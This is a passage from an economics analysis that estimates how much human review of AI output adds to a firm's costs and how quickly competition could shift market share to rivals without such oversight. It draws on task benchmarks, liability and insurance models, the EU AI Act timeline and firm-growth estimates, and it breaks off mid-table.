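Oversight might still improve a firm's chances of surviving by making earnings steadier. If reviewers prevented enough large losses to halve the standard deviation in the example to $5 million, the firm could pay for oversight, keep its payouts at $4 million and again have a 98% chance.

The theorem gives no useful date either. At an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas imply that the invented firm, run for maximum profit, would last about 370 years on average without oversight and about 120 years with it. Real firms do not last nearly that long. One reason for the gap is that the model treats each year's luck as independent, while persistent profits make bad years come in runs. A rough correction for a λ of 0.62 multiplies the variance by 4.3 and shortens the averages to about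 68 and 24 years. A higher λ would shorten them further, so slow-fading profits do not always help a firm with oversight.

People do not necessarily follow the profit-maximising policy. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had laboratory subjects withdraw money from a randomly changing reserve. When profit maximisation and survival conflicted sharply, subjects persistently kept more cash than the profit-maximising policy required. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain this, and Oprea attributes it to a bias towards survival. If managers share this bias, it could lead them to drop the reviewers to build up cash.

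Two assumptions limit how the theorem applies to an industry that uses AI. The first is that competitors cannot copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If they could, investors would have no reason to finance any firm that did not maximise profits, and Friedman's argument would hold. Any delay in copying satisfies this assumption. Competitors may be able to drop oversight quickly, but they would also have to copy everything else that makes the best firm productive, including its staff, customers and data.

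The second assumption is that nobody takes the firm over. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model but accept that the threat of one may restrain a manager who holds on to too much money. Costly oversight could similarly attract a buyer who plans to end it. At an interest rate of 5%, saving $3 million a year is worth $60 million, so the takeover would be profitable if the premium, fees and disruption cost less than that. A firm can therefore be profitable enough to pay for oversight indefinitely and still have a new owner end it.

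## Estimating how much oversight adds to a firm's costs

The previous section used an invented oversight cost of 3 points of return. The best evidence for a real figure comes from single tasks, where researchers have compared what it costs to have an expert do the work, to run an AI model, and to have an expert check the model's output. The estimates below cover what a firm spends on oversight, without subtracting the losses that review prevents.

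### What a reviewed task costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own fields. Each task included a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The cost comparison uses a public subset of 220 tasks. Each of these took a professional an average of 404 minutes, which cost an average of $361 at the occupation's median wage. Other professionals then compared the models' versions with the human ones without being told which was which.

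The best-known result is that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios pointed out in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that this figure counts only the time the model runs and the price its developer charges for running it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts, so it did a $361 task for about 76 cents.

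A firm with oversight also pays someone to check the work and to redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total as

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of an expert's review, H the cost of an expert doing the whole task, and w the probability that the model's version passes review. The model tries once, the expert reviews the result, and if it fails, the expert does the task from scratch. Review took 109 minutes on average, so R is $86. The estimate of w is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's version, which was 39% for GPT-5. The expected cost is then $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Having the expert do the whole task costs $361, only 1.18 times as much.

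The expert could instead keep asking for new versions until one passes. This takes 1/w attempts on average, each costing M + R, so the expected cost is (M + R)/w.

| Model | Graders preferred the model's version | Times cheaper than an expert, no review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
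| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A value below 1 means that using the model raised the cost. GPT-4o was by far the cheapest of the four models to run, but it was the only one that cost more than an expert once someone had to check its work.

Most of the $307 is the cost of redoing failed work, which is probably overestimated because a version can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When graders re-examined the GPT-5 versions that had lost, they rated only about 29% of them unfit for use. If the expert redid only those, which make up about 18% of all tasks, the expected cost would be about $151, and the expert's own work would cost 2.4 times as much.

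*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates limits rather than guessing how much repair a failed draft needs. With review, GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as an expert. The lower limit assumes that the expert completely redoes every failed draft, and the upper limit assumes that repairs take no time. Review alone takes 27% of the time an expert needs for the whole task, so even an instant and perfect model could be at most 3.7 times as fast. The same calculation for cost gives a maximum reduction by a factor of 4.2. As models improve, less work has to be redone, so review will become nearly the whole expense unless it gets cheaper.

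### Newer figures for the model and the reviewer

Two ratios are enough to describe a reviewed task. They are the model's cost (m) and the review cost (r), each as a fraction of the original human cost. For GPT-5, the GDPval figures give an m of about 0.002 and an r of 0.24.

Later measurements of m are mostly a little higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model costs less than 1% as much as an expert on GDPval tasks, again without counting review. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the same 220 tasks on five freely available models and found average costs of $0.86 to $4.12 a task. Dividing these by $361 gives an m between 0.002 and 0.011. The comparison is rough because their averages give more weight to tasks from larger sectors of the economy.

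Real workplaces may spend more on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. In April 2026 the company spent about $856 per developer on Anthropic's coding tool, and the average developer submitted 44 code changes, so each change used about $19 of AI. Before the order, developers submitted about 21 changes a month. Assuming a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, each change used to cost about $700, so m is just under 0.03.

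Evidence on r is thinner, and no study from 2026 seems to provide a replacement for the $86. Zeinali and colleagues leave expert review out of their cost per task. They report that experts who used AI spent about 23% less time than experts who didn't, but the remaining 77% includes prompting, waiting and correcting as well as review, and different people did the assisted and unassisted work. The figure suggests only that human time can stay high when a person works alongside the model from start to finish.

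The $86 is an approximation based on how long graders took to compare versions of a task for the first time. It may be too high, because comparing two or more versions may take longer than checking one, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to get faster with practice. But graders had to decide which version was better, which is easier than finding every error in a version.

Having another AI do the first round of checking does not necessarily reduce r. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's automated reviewer and found that it increased maintainers' work, at least in the period studied. After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per proposed change and reviewed 10% more changes.

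Better models could reduce r, though slowly. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking. In his example, a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. The review time that minimises the total time lost is about 12 minutes if one draft in ten contains an error and less than a minute if one in a hundred does. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. A constant r therefore describes a firm that keeps checking just as thoroughly while its models improve, perhaps because its own policy or a regulator requires it.

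The running example uses round numbers, m = 0.01 and r = 0.20, which are illustrative but close to the measured values. It leaves out the cost of redoing failed work.

### From one task to a whole firm

Set a firm's costs before AI at 1. The AI-handled share, a, is the part of those costs that went on work now given to AI. The rest, 1 − a, stays as it was and includes rent, materials and everything that people still do. A firm without oversight pays a·m for the AI-handled work, and a firm with oversight pays a(m + r). If both firms hand over the same share and produce the same output, the ratio of their unit costs is

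[1 − a + a(m + r)] / [1 − a + a·m]

The natural logarithm of this ratio is the cost gap, d. Later steps use d because growth rates respond to proportional differences in cost.

| AI-handled share (a) | Cost with oversight (original cost = 1) | Cost without oversight | Ratio | Cost gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.763 | 0.703 | 1.085 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
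| 0.7 | 0.447 | 0.307 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.289 | 0.109 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.218 | 0.020 | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 21 | 3.04 |

When AI handles 30% of the work, the firm with oversight costs 8.5% more to run than its rival. It costs 2.65 times as much when AI handles 90% of the work, and 21 times as much when AI handles all of it.

Only the last figure resembles the comparison for a single task, where 21 cents of reviewed work competes with one cent of unreviewed work. The reason is easier to see if the ratio is rewritten as

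1 + a·r / (1 − a + a·m)

The numerator, a·r, is the firm's spending on oversight. It rises steadily with a but never exceeds a fifth of the original costs. The denominator is the rival's total costs, which fall from 0.703 to 0.01 as a goes from 0.3 to 1. When a is low, most of both firms' costs come from work that people still do, so the difference in the AI-handled part has little effect on the totals. The rival's costs fall to half those of the firm with oversight only when a reaches 0.84, and to a tenth only at about 0.988. At an AI-handled share of 0.3, the firm's disadvantage is about the size of an ordinary difference between competitors, so a forecaster who applied the factor of 21 from a single task to the whole firm would greatly overestimate it.

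The firm with oversight also gains from AI. At a share of 0.9, its costs are 71% lower than before, so its accounts could look very healthy while a rival undercuts it by more than half.

Many firms can never get close to a share of 1, because much of their spending isn't on work. If office work makes up 40% of a manufacturer's costs and AI takes over all of it, a is 0.4 and oversight adds 13%. The very large ratios apply to businesses that sell little besides work done on a computer, and even these pay for premises, insurance and sales.

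Changing m and r has very different effects at different shares:

| Case | Ratio at a = 0.3 | Ratio at a = 0.9 | Ratio at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (m = 0.01, r = 0.20) | 1.09 | 2.65 | 21 |
| Cheaper model (m = 0.002) | 1.09 | 2.77 | 101 |
| More expensive model (m = 0.05) | 1.08 | 2.24 | 5 |
| Review of one output in four (r = 0.05) | 1.02 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Review plus redoing unfit work (r = 0.40) | 1.17 | 4.30 | 41 |

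The price of the model has little effect on the result until AI handles nearly everything, when the effect becomes very large. At a share of 1, the ratio is 1 + r/m, and the published figures are consistent with values of m for which the same oversight could make a firm anywhere from 5 to 101 times as expensive as its rival. The ratio of 21 is therefore much less reliable than the 8.5%. The cost of review affects the result at every share, so the lack of a newer measurement of it is an important gap.

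The row with r = 0.40 uses the GPT-5 estimate from above, in which the expert redoes the roughly 18% of tasks where the model's version is unfit for use. A rival without oversight would send those unfit versions to customers. The reviewing firm would recover part of its extra cost through fewer complaints and claims, so this row overstates the net cost of oversight the most.

### How quickly AI could take over the work

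Since the ratio depends heavily on a, a forecaster needs to know how fast a is rising. The closest thing to a running measure is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

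The score rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months. A straight line through the two scores would reach 90% around March 2028, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve would reach it around September 2027. Two scores are too few to tell which curve is right, or whether the remaining projects are much harder than the ones AI can already do.

The index is a success rate on a set of projects, whereas a is a share of one firm's costs, so the index can be higher or lower than a. If the two were equal, oversight in the running example would have added 0.5% to a firm's costs in October 2025 and 14% in November 2026.

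A firm's AI-handled share could be well above the index, because an agent that fails a whole project may still do most of its steps, and the firm can give it just those steps. The index covers only remote freelance work. A hospital or a supermarket chain has mostly other costs, so its share would be far lower.

Firms are also slow to use the AI models that are available. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated workers using a chatbot for the tasks of every occupation in the United States. It estimates that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. But actual use of Anthropic's Claude was low for 79% of the tasks with large potential time savings. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, the main obstacles it identified were privacy and software that the chatbot couldn't reach.

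Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% on a benchmark of harder professional work, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, in the same month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects. GPT-5.2 had already matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. An average of these scores would mean little, because nobody has weighted the tasks by what a particular firm spends on them.

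A better estimate of *a* would come from a firm's own budget. An insurer, for example, could add up what it used to spend on the claims work that AI now does and divide the sum by its total costs at the time. The Remote Labor Index is more useful as a warning of how fast *a* could rise. If scores keep rising as they have, some firms that sell only remote work could move from the table's flat part to its steep part within a year or two.

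### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

The ratio above doesn't include the cost of the delay that oversight causes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a GDPval task and the reviewer needed 109 minutes, so a reviewed result took 25 times as long to arrive, even if the reviewer started immediately.

How much this matters depends on whether the next task has to wait for the review. Suppose each task uses the result of the one before. A model that runs day and night could complete 320 tasks in 24 hours. If one person working an eight-hour shift has to approve each result before the next task starts, the firm would complete about four a day. Reviewers on three shifts would raise that to about thirteen, but hiring more people for the same shift would not help unless they could divide up a single review. When tasks are independent, a firm can employ more reviewers, and the delay costs it money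 only if customers care about it.

Reviewers also become busier as AI produces more work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same mismatch in other organisations between the volume of AI-assisted code and the capacity to review it.

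Doubling a reviewer's workload can much more than double the time tasks wait for review. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and tasks arriving at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of a review, where u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is about 0.8 review lengths when the reviewer is busy 45% of the time, and 9 review lengths at 90%. If a review takes 109 minutes, the longer wait is about 16 working hours.

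He and colleagues measured much smaller delays. After the order to double output, changes that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company did not assign the label at random, so AI may not be the whole cause. The company also kept its queues short by reducing the share of changes that at least one person reviewed from 89% to 68%. Without that reduction, the wait would probably have been longer.

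Losses from delay vary too much between businesses to give a general figure. An accountant's client may not notice an extra day, while a firm that trades securities or answers cyberattacks could lose most of the value of the work in an hour. For trading and cybersecurity firms, the running example gives too small a gap even if m, r and a are right.

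## Subtracting what oversight saves or earns

The cost gap in the previous section counts everything a firm spends on review, but competitive pressure depends on the net cost, which can be negative.

Suppose that reviewing a task costs $20, 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, each error costs $1,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.80 × $1,000, or $40 a task. A firm that bears these losses itself earns $20 more per task with oversight, and a rival that dismisses its reviewers lowers its own profit.

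If the firm bears just a quarter of each loss, review saves it $10 and has a net cost of $10. If errors fall to 1%, review saves $8 and has a net cost of $12, even for a firm that bears every loss in full. In general,

net cost of oversight = R − e·q·b·L − g

where R is the cost of review, e the error rate, q the share of errors that reviewers catch, b the share of the loss that the firm bears, L the loss per error, and g any extra revenue that oversight brings in. With no extra revenue, review breaks even at an error rate of R/(q·b·L). That is 2.5% for a firm that bears the whole loss and 10% for one that bears a quarter. The formula leaves out the cost of repairing the errors that reviewers find. If an expert redid those tasks for $100 each, repairs would add $4 a task.

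A firm might drop review in either of the last two cases. When the error rate is 1%, $20 of review prevents only $8 of losses, so ending it saves $12 a task overall. But when the error rate is 5% and the firm bears a quarter of the loss, ending review saves the firm $10 a task and costs other people $30.

Review can stay profitable as models improve, because the cost of each error can rise as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 1%, review breaks even when an error costs $2,500. A firm could reach that figure by giving its more reliable AI larger contracts to handle.

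### What prevented losses do to the cost gap

A rival without reviewers pays for its share of the errors it lets through, which raises its costs too. If an expert would charge $100 for the task in the running example, the model costs $1 and review costs $20, the same proportions as in the break-even example. With a 5% error rate and full liability, a reviewed task costs $31, including the errors that reviewers miss, and an unreviewed one costs $51. The last three columns below give the unit cost of a firm with oversight divided by that of its rival, at different shares of work handled by AI (a).

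| Error rate and share of loss borne | Reviewed task | Unreviewed task | a = 0.3 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses counted (previous section) | $21.00 | $1.00 | 1.09 | 2.65 | 21 |
| 5%, firm bears a quarter | $23.50 | $13.50 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 1.7 |
| 5%, firm bears all | $31.00 | $51.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| 1%, firm bears all | $23.00 | $11.00 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 2.1 |
| 0.1%, firm bears all | $21.20 | $2.00 | 1.08 | 2.46 | 10.6 |

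The difference is therefore 21-fold only if the rival's errors cost it almost nothing. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio falls to about 2, because the rival's expected losses of $10 a task are ten times the price of the model. The correction shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. At an error rate of 0.1%, the ratios for shares of 0.3 and 0.9 are close to those that ignore losses.

### Why firms may drop review that is worth having

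*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, contains the most developed model of this problem. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives task i two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w·t(i)/S

K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the time until a mistake in the task is discovered, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but a bad venture-capital investment may take years to discover, and whoever approved it is responsible until then.

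Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and verify it when that costs less than their verification budget. The share of tasks worth automating is w·K, where w is the wage and K is computing power, so doubling K doubles the share until it reaches 1. The cost to verify does not depend on K. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a region that Catalini, Hui and Wu call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They also expect experience (S) to decline, since people acquire it through the routine work that AI takes over. If S halves and wages stay the same, the cost to verify doubles.

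Expensive verification would not by itself lead a firm to deploy unchecked AI, because the firm could leave the task to people. The model's answer is that the firm avoids part of the harm. It chooses its verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − v(B))A

C(B) is what the firm spends on verification, ℓ is the price it pays for unverified failures, τ is how closely the AI does what people intend (from 0 to 1), v(B) is the share of output that is verified, and A is the amount of AI labour the firm uses. ℓ corresponds to the share of losses borne in the break-even example, and 1 − τ corresponds to the error rate. The best budget rises with ℓ and falls with τ. If ℓ is close to zero, the second term disappears and the firm cuts verification to the minimum, however much harm results.

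### Which assumptions carry the argument

This last result depends on leaving revenue out of the expression for the budget. In the firm's full profit function, verification also raises the output the firm can sell. With revenue included, a firm that faces no liability would still pay for any verification that adds more to its sales than it costs.

The model also implies that firms verify more as they use more AI, because each improvement in checking then covers more output. That is reasonable for automated tests, which a firm can write once and run any number of times. But a person who reads every output costs $20 a task at any volume, so growth gives the firm no new reason to keep human reviewers.

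Catalini, Hui and Wu also make two arguments about experience that need different assumptions about pay. To explain why expert checking may become unaffordable, they consider wages that rise more than proportionally with experience. Under that assumption, their formula makes verification cheaper when experience falls, which contradicts the claim that losing junior staff will make it more expensive.

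The most important assumption for human oversight is that AI cannot do the checking reliably. They allow for an AI checker whose cost falls with K, but argue that it would share the blind spots of the system it checks. They assume this correlation and do not measure it. Good AI checkers would make the economy safer but human oversight harder to justify. If an AI checker in the break-even example catches 60% of the errors at almost no cost, the remaining error rate is 2%. A human reviewer who catches 80% of those errors saves $16, so the $20 review no longer pays, even under full liability. If shared blind spots limit the AI checker to 20% of the errors, human review still saves $32, which is more than it costs.

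The model counts unverified output as worthless, although 95% of it would be correct in the example. The paper's warning of a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real benefit, depends heavily on this assumption. Even without it, a firm has a reason to skip review whenever a reviewer costs more than the firm's own share of the losses prevented. But the core model takes wages and verification budgets as given, and the paper only sketches the part in which firms choose their budgets.

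### Liability and insurance

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. In the example with 5% errors, raising the firm's share of the loss from a quarter to the whole changes oversight from a net cost of $10 to a net gain of $20, so the firm has a reason to keep it rather than drop it. At an error rate of 1%, oversight still has a net cost of $12 even when the firm pays for every loss.

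Rare disasters are harder to deal with, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose that one task in ten million causes a $1 billion loss, which averages $100 a task. A firm with $100 million of assets can lose at most a tenth of the $1 billion, or $10 a task on average. Review that prevents 80% of such disasters is worth $80 a task to society as a whole and $8 to the firm. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose compulsory insurance, or financial guarantees in proportion to the potential harm, but concede that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic risks of the most advanced systems.

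Insurance helps oversight only if firms that use oversight pay lower premiums. A firm with full cover and a flat premium saves nothing by preventing errors, so review costs it the full $20 again. If the insurer can see that reviewers are at work and takes the $40 of prevented losses off the premium, the firm gains $20 again. To set such prices, insurers would need incident reports and logs of what AI systems did, and the paper recommends that regulators require both.

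One company's record of failures can also help all the others find the same faults, but being liable for its own losses does not reward it for helping them. The paper therefore recommends that governments fund shared test data and incident registries.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to keep paying experts where liability is strong, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to compete over who can guarantee the result. Where liability is weaker, they expect experts to check only samples, or nothing at all. A forecast for a single industry therefore needs an estimate of how much of the loss its firms bear, which courts, contracts and insurers determine.

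### Rules that bind every competitor

A law can remove the cost gap without changing who pays for errors. If every competitor must buy the same $20 review, the ratio of their costs is 1 whatever share of the work AI handles. Prices will be higher and customers may buy less, but no competitor gains customers by skipping review.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. *Article 14* of the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

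Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier date falls between the previous section's two extrapolations of when AI agents might complete 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so AI could be doing most remote work by the time the duties take effect.

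Even then, the amended rules will exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling units of the same model. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A lender with an older credit-scoring system could therefore have lower oversight costs than one that buys a new system in 2028. The advantage may not last long, since the lender would have to forgo better models to keep it.

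Other systems are exempt because they don't meet the definition of high risk. Under *Article 6*, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Firms with systems just outside the definition can compete with firms whose systems barely meet it.

According to *Recital 22*, the Act also covers firms outside the EU when they intend their system's output for use inside it, so a European company can't avoid the oversight duty by contracting the work abroad. Firms outside the EU that serve only other markets are not covered, but *Article 2* covers every deployer based in the EU. A European exporter may therefore have to pay for oversight while its local rivals in, say, Brazil do not.

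The largest gap may be between firms that both comply. *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" but sets no minimum amount of review per decision. Its only numerical requirement, confirmation by at least two people, applies to remote biometric identification. *Article 26* leaves firms free to organise their own resources. One firm might have someone read every output, while another might have someone check one output in four and watch for anomalies.

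If regulators accept both arrangements, the more thorough firm in the running example has 6% higher costs at an AI-handled share of 0.3 and 88% higher costs at 0.9, before counting any losses that the extra review prevents. Competition could then reduce oversight to the minimum that regulators accept. A forecaster can treat the duty as setting that minimum from December 2027, though how much oversight it requires won't be clear until it is enforced.

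### Whether buyers will pay for it

The remaining term in the formula is extra revenue. A firm that bears a quarter of its losses needs another $10 a task to break even. If its customers bear the other three-quarters, review saves them $30, so they should be willing to pay the $10, provided they know about the review and believe it works. If the harm falls on strangers, nobody in the transaction has a reason to pay. Customers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay either, and Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that cheap unaudited work could then drive out audited work. But they predict that work with credible labels such as "human-made" and "human-approved" will sell for higher prices.

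In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether buyers pay more for human work by running an experimental market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants in three studies. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. Each game began as a plain black-and-white version, and the designer had three rounds to change it and could play the new version after each one. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same coding agent and could neither test nor revise the result.

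Participants then tried games made by others and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play one for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the game only if the price was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate that maximum. The game's designer received the stated maximum as a bonus.

On average, buyers would pay $0.47 for a game designed by AI alone and $0.37 for one designed by a person with AI. The designers had expected buyers to pay 9 cents more for the games designed by a person with AI. A second study recruited 180 people who worked in creative jobs, including 51 from the video-game industry, and a third had 549 new buyers value the games. Those buyers also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's.

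To find out whether buyers valued human work for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann showed some of them labels saying whether a human or the AI had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents among buyers who did not see the labels and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.79). Buyers who saw the labels remembered them correctly for 93% of games, and those who did not could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

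The experiment found no premium for human work, but it could have missed a modest one. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the label might have added as much as 7 cents to the value of a human-designed game, nearly a fifth of the average price in the first study. That premium would cover the gross cost of oversight when the AI-handled share is 0.3 and oversight adds 8.5% to a firm's costs, but not when the share is 0.9.

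It is weaker evidence about oversight than about authorship. AI coded every game in the market, and people contributed the ideas and instructions. Nobody sold an AI-designed game that a person had checked. Buyers also tried each game before naming a price and risked only a minute of boredom if they chose badly, so a reviewer could have told them little they didn't know. A patient who receives an AI diagnosis, or a company that buys AI-written security software, may not discover a mistake until it has done serious damage.

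Conlon and Schwardmann's result is a reason not to add a premium just because a human is involved, at least for ordinary creative products. How much checking is worth to buyers who cannot judge the work themselves is a separate question. Answering it would require a market in which some sellers have people review the AI's output, others do not, and undetected errors cost the buyer money. Until someone measures this, setting g at zero is a cautious assumption for a forecast, though it probably overstates the net cost of oversight where customers bear most of the losses.

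## Converting a cost gap into lost market share

When AI handles 30% of the work in the running example, a rival without human oversight has unit costs about 8% lower than a firm with it. The rival can cut its prices, or keep them and invest the extra profit in expansion. Either way, it should grow faster than the firm with oversight, and the difference in growth rates determines how quickly business moves to firms without oversight. The calculation below covers only this shift between firms and assumes that no firm changes its oversight practice.

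Evolutionary economists describe the process with the replicator equation. In the general form given by Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, a firm's market share grows if its productivity is above the industry average and shrinks if it is below. The simplest version makes growth proportional to the lead:

growth rate of a firm's share = κ(x − x̄)

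Here x is the natural logarithm of the firm's productivity and x̄ is the industry average of x, weighted by market share. The growth response, κ (kappa), is how much faster a firm grows per year for each log point of productivity advantage. One log point is a difference of 1 in x, which makes one firm about 2.7 times as productive as another. If two firms pay the same prices for labour and materials, a cost gap of d between them is also a productivity gap of d.

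Suppose that firms with oversight hold a share s of the market, and that rivals without it hold the rest and are more productive by d. The average is then (1 − s)d above the firms with oversight and s·d below the rivals, so

growth rate of the share with oversight = −κ(1 − s)d

growth rate of the rivals' share = κ·s·d

The first rate minus the second is −κd, whatever the value of s. The odds, s/(1 − s), therefore shrink at the constant rate κd. When firms with oversight have half the market the odds are 1, and when they have a tenth the odds are 1/9. The time between the two is

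t = ln 9 / (κd)

or about 2.2/(κd) years. If firms with oversight start with 90% of the market, reaching a tenth takes twice as long, because the fall from 90% to half also divides the odds by nine. If the cost gap changes from year to year, the fall from half to a tenth is complete once the yearly values of κd add up to 2.2.

### Measuring the growth response

The most useful estimates of κ come from American factories. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) used about two million annual observations of manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They measured each plant's productivity as output relative to labour, capital, materials and energy, and compared it with the average for the same narrow industry and year. They then estimated how much faster more productive plants added staff over the following year, counting closures as the largest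 possible fall in employment.

The results compare an average plant with one that is one standard deviation more productive. The standard deviation was about 0.40 log points in high-tech manufacturing, which includes computers, semiconductors, medicines and aircraft, and 0.37 in the rest of manufacturing. A plant 0.40 log points above the average is about 1.5 times as productive, and dividing its extra annual growth by 0.40 gives κ. Among plants owned by young high-tech firms in the 1990s, for example, the more productive plant grew 16 percentage points a year faster than the average one, so κ was 0.16/0.40 = 0.40.

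| Plants | Extra growth, 1980s (points a year) | 1990s | 2000s | κ in the 1990s | κ in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 | 16 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| High-tech, mature firms | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Other manufacturing, young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Other manufacturing, mature firms | just over 5 | just over 5 | just under 5 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Young firms, those less than five years old, respond much more strongly than mature ones, so κ is likely to be higher in an industry of AI start-ups than among established insurers.

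American retail provides a rough check on these values. Decker and colleagues mention that retailers with a single shop went from half of the sector's sales and employment in 1977 to a third in 2007. They lost the business almost entirely to national chains that were about 0.30 log points more productive. The odds of a sale going to a single-shop retailer halved in thirty years, so κ was ln 2/(0.30 × 30), or 0.077, almost the same as for mature high-tech firms in the 2000s. This calculation uses actual market shares, but it assumes that the productivity gap stayed at 0.30 throughout and that nothing else drew customers to the chains.

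The journal version, *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020), confirms that growth now responds less to productivity, but some of the estimates published with it are higher. A plant that reports too few staff one year appears to grow the next, which can distort the result. To reduce this problem, *Online Appendix for "Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity"* predicts each plant's starting employment from an earlier year's figure. It also uses a productivity measure that reflects demand for a plant's products as well as its efficiency. With these changes, κ for manufacturing as a whole was 0.44 for young firms and 0.31 for mature ones at the start of the period. The estimated trend lowers these to about 0.31 and 0.25 by 2010.

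Only one set of estimates covers most of the private economy, including the service firms most likely to hand the bulk of their work to AI. It measures productivity as sales per worker and starts in the late 1990s. When Decker and colleagues corrected both starting employment and productivity in this way, κ was 0.15 for young firms and 0.11 for mature ones. Correcting only starting employment gave 0.32 and 0.26. The American evidence is therefore consistent with a κ anywhere between 0.075 and 0.40, depending on the type of firm, the decade and the method.

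### Times for the running example

The table combines the cost gaps calculated earlier with three estimates of κ: 0.40 for young high-tech firms in the 1990s, 0.225 for young high-tech firms in the 2000s, and 0.075 for mature high-tech firms in the 2000s. Each entry is the number of years firms with oversight take to fall from half the market to a tenth of it.

| AI-handled share (a) | Cost gap (d) | κ = 0.40 | κ = 0.225 | κ = 0.075 |
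|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 67 | 119 | 358 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 30 | 54 | 162 |
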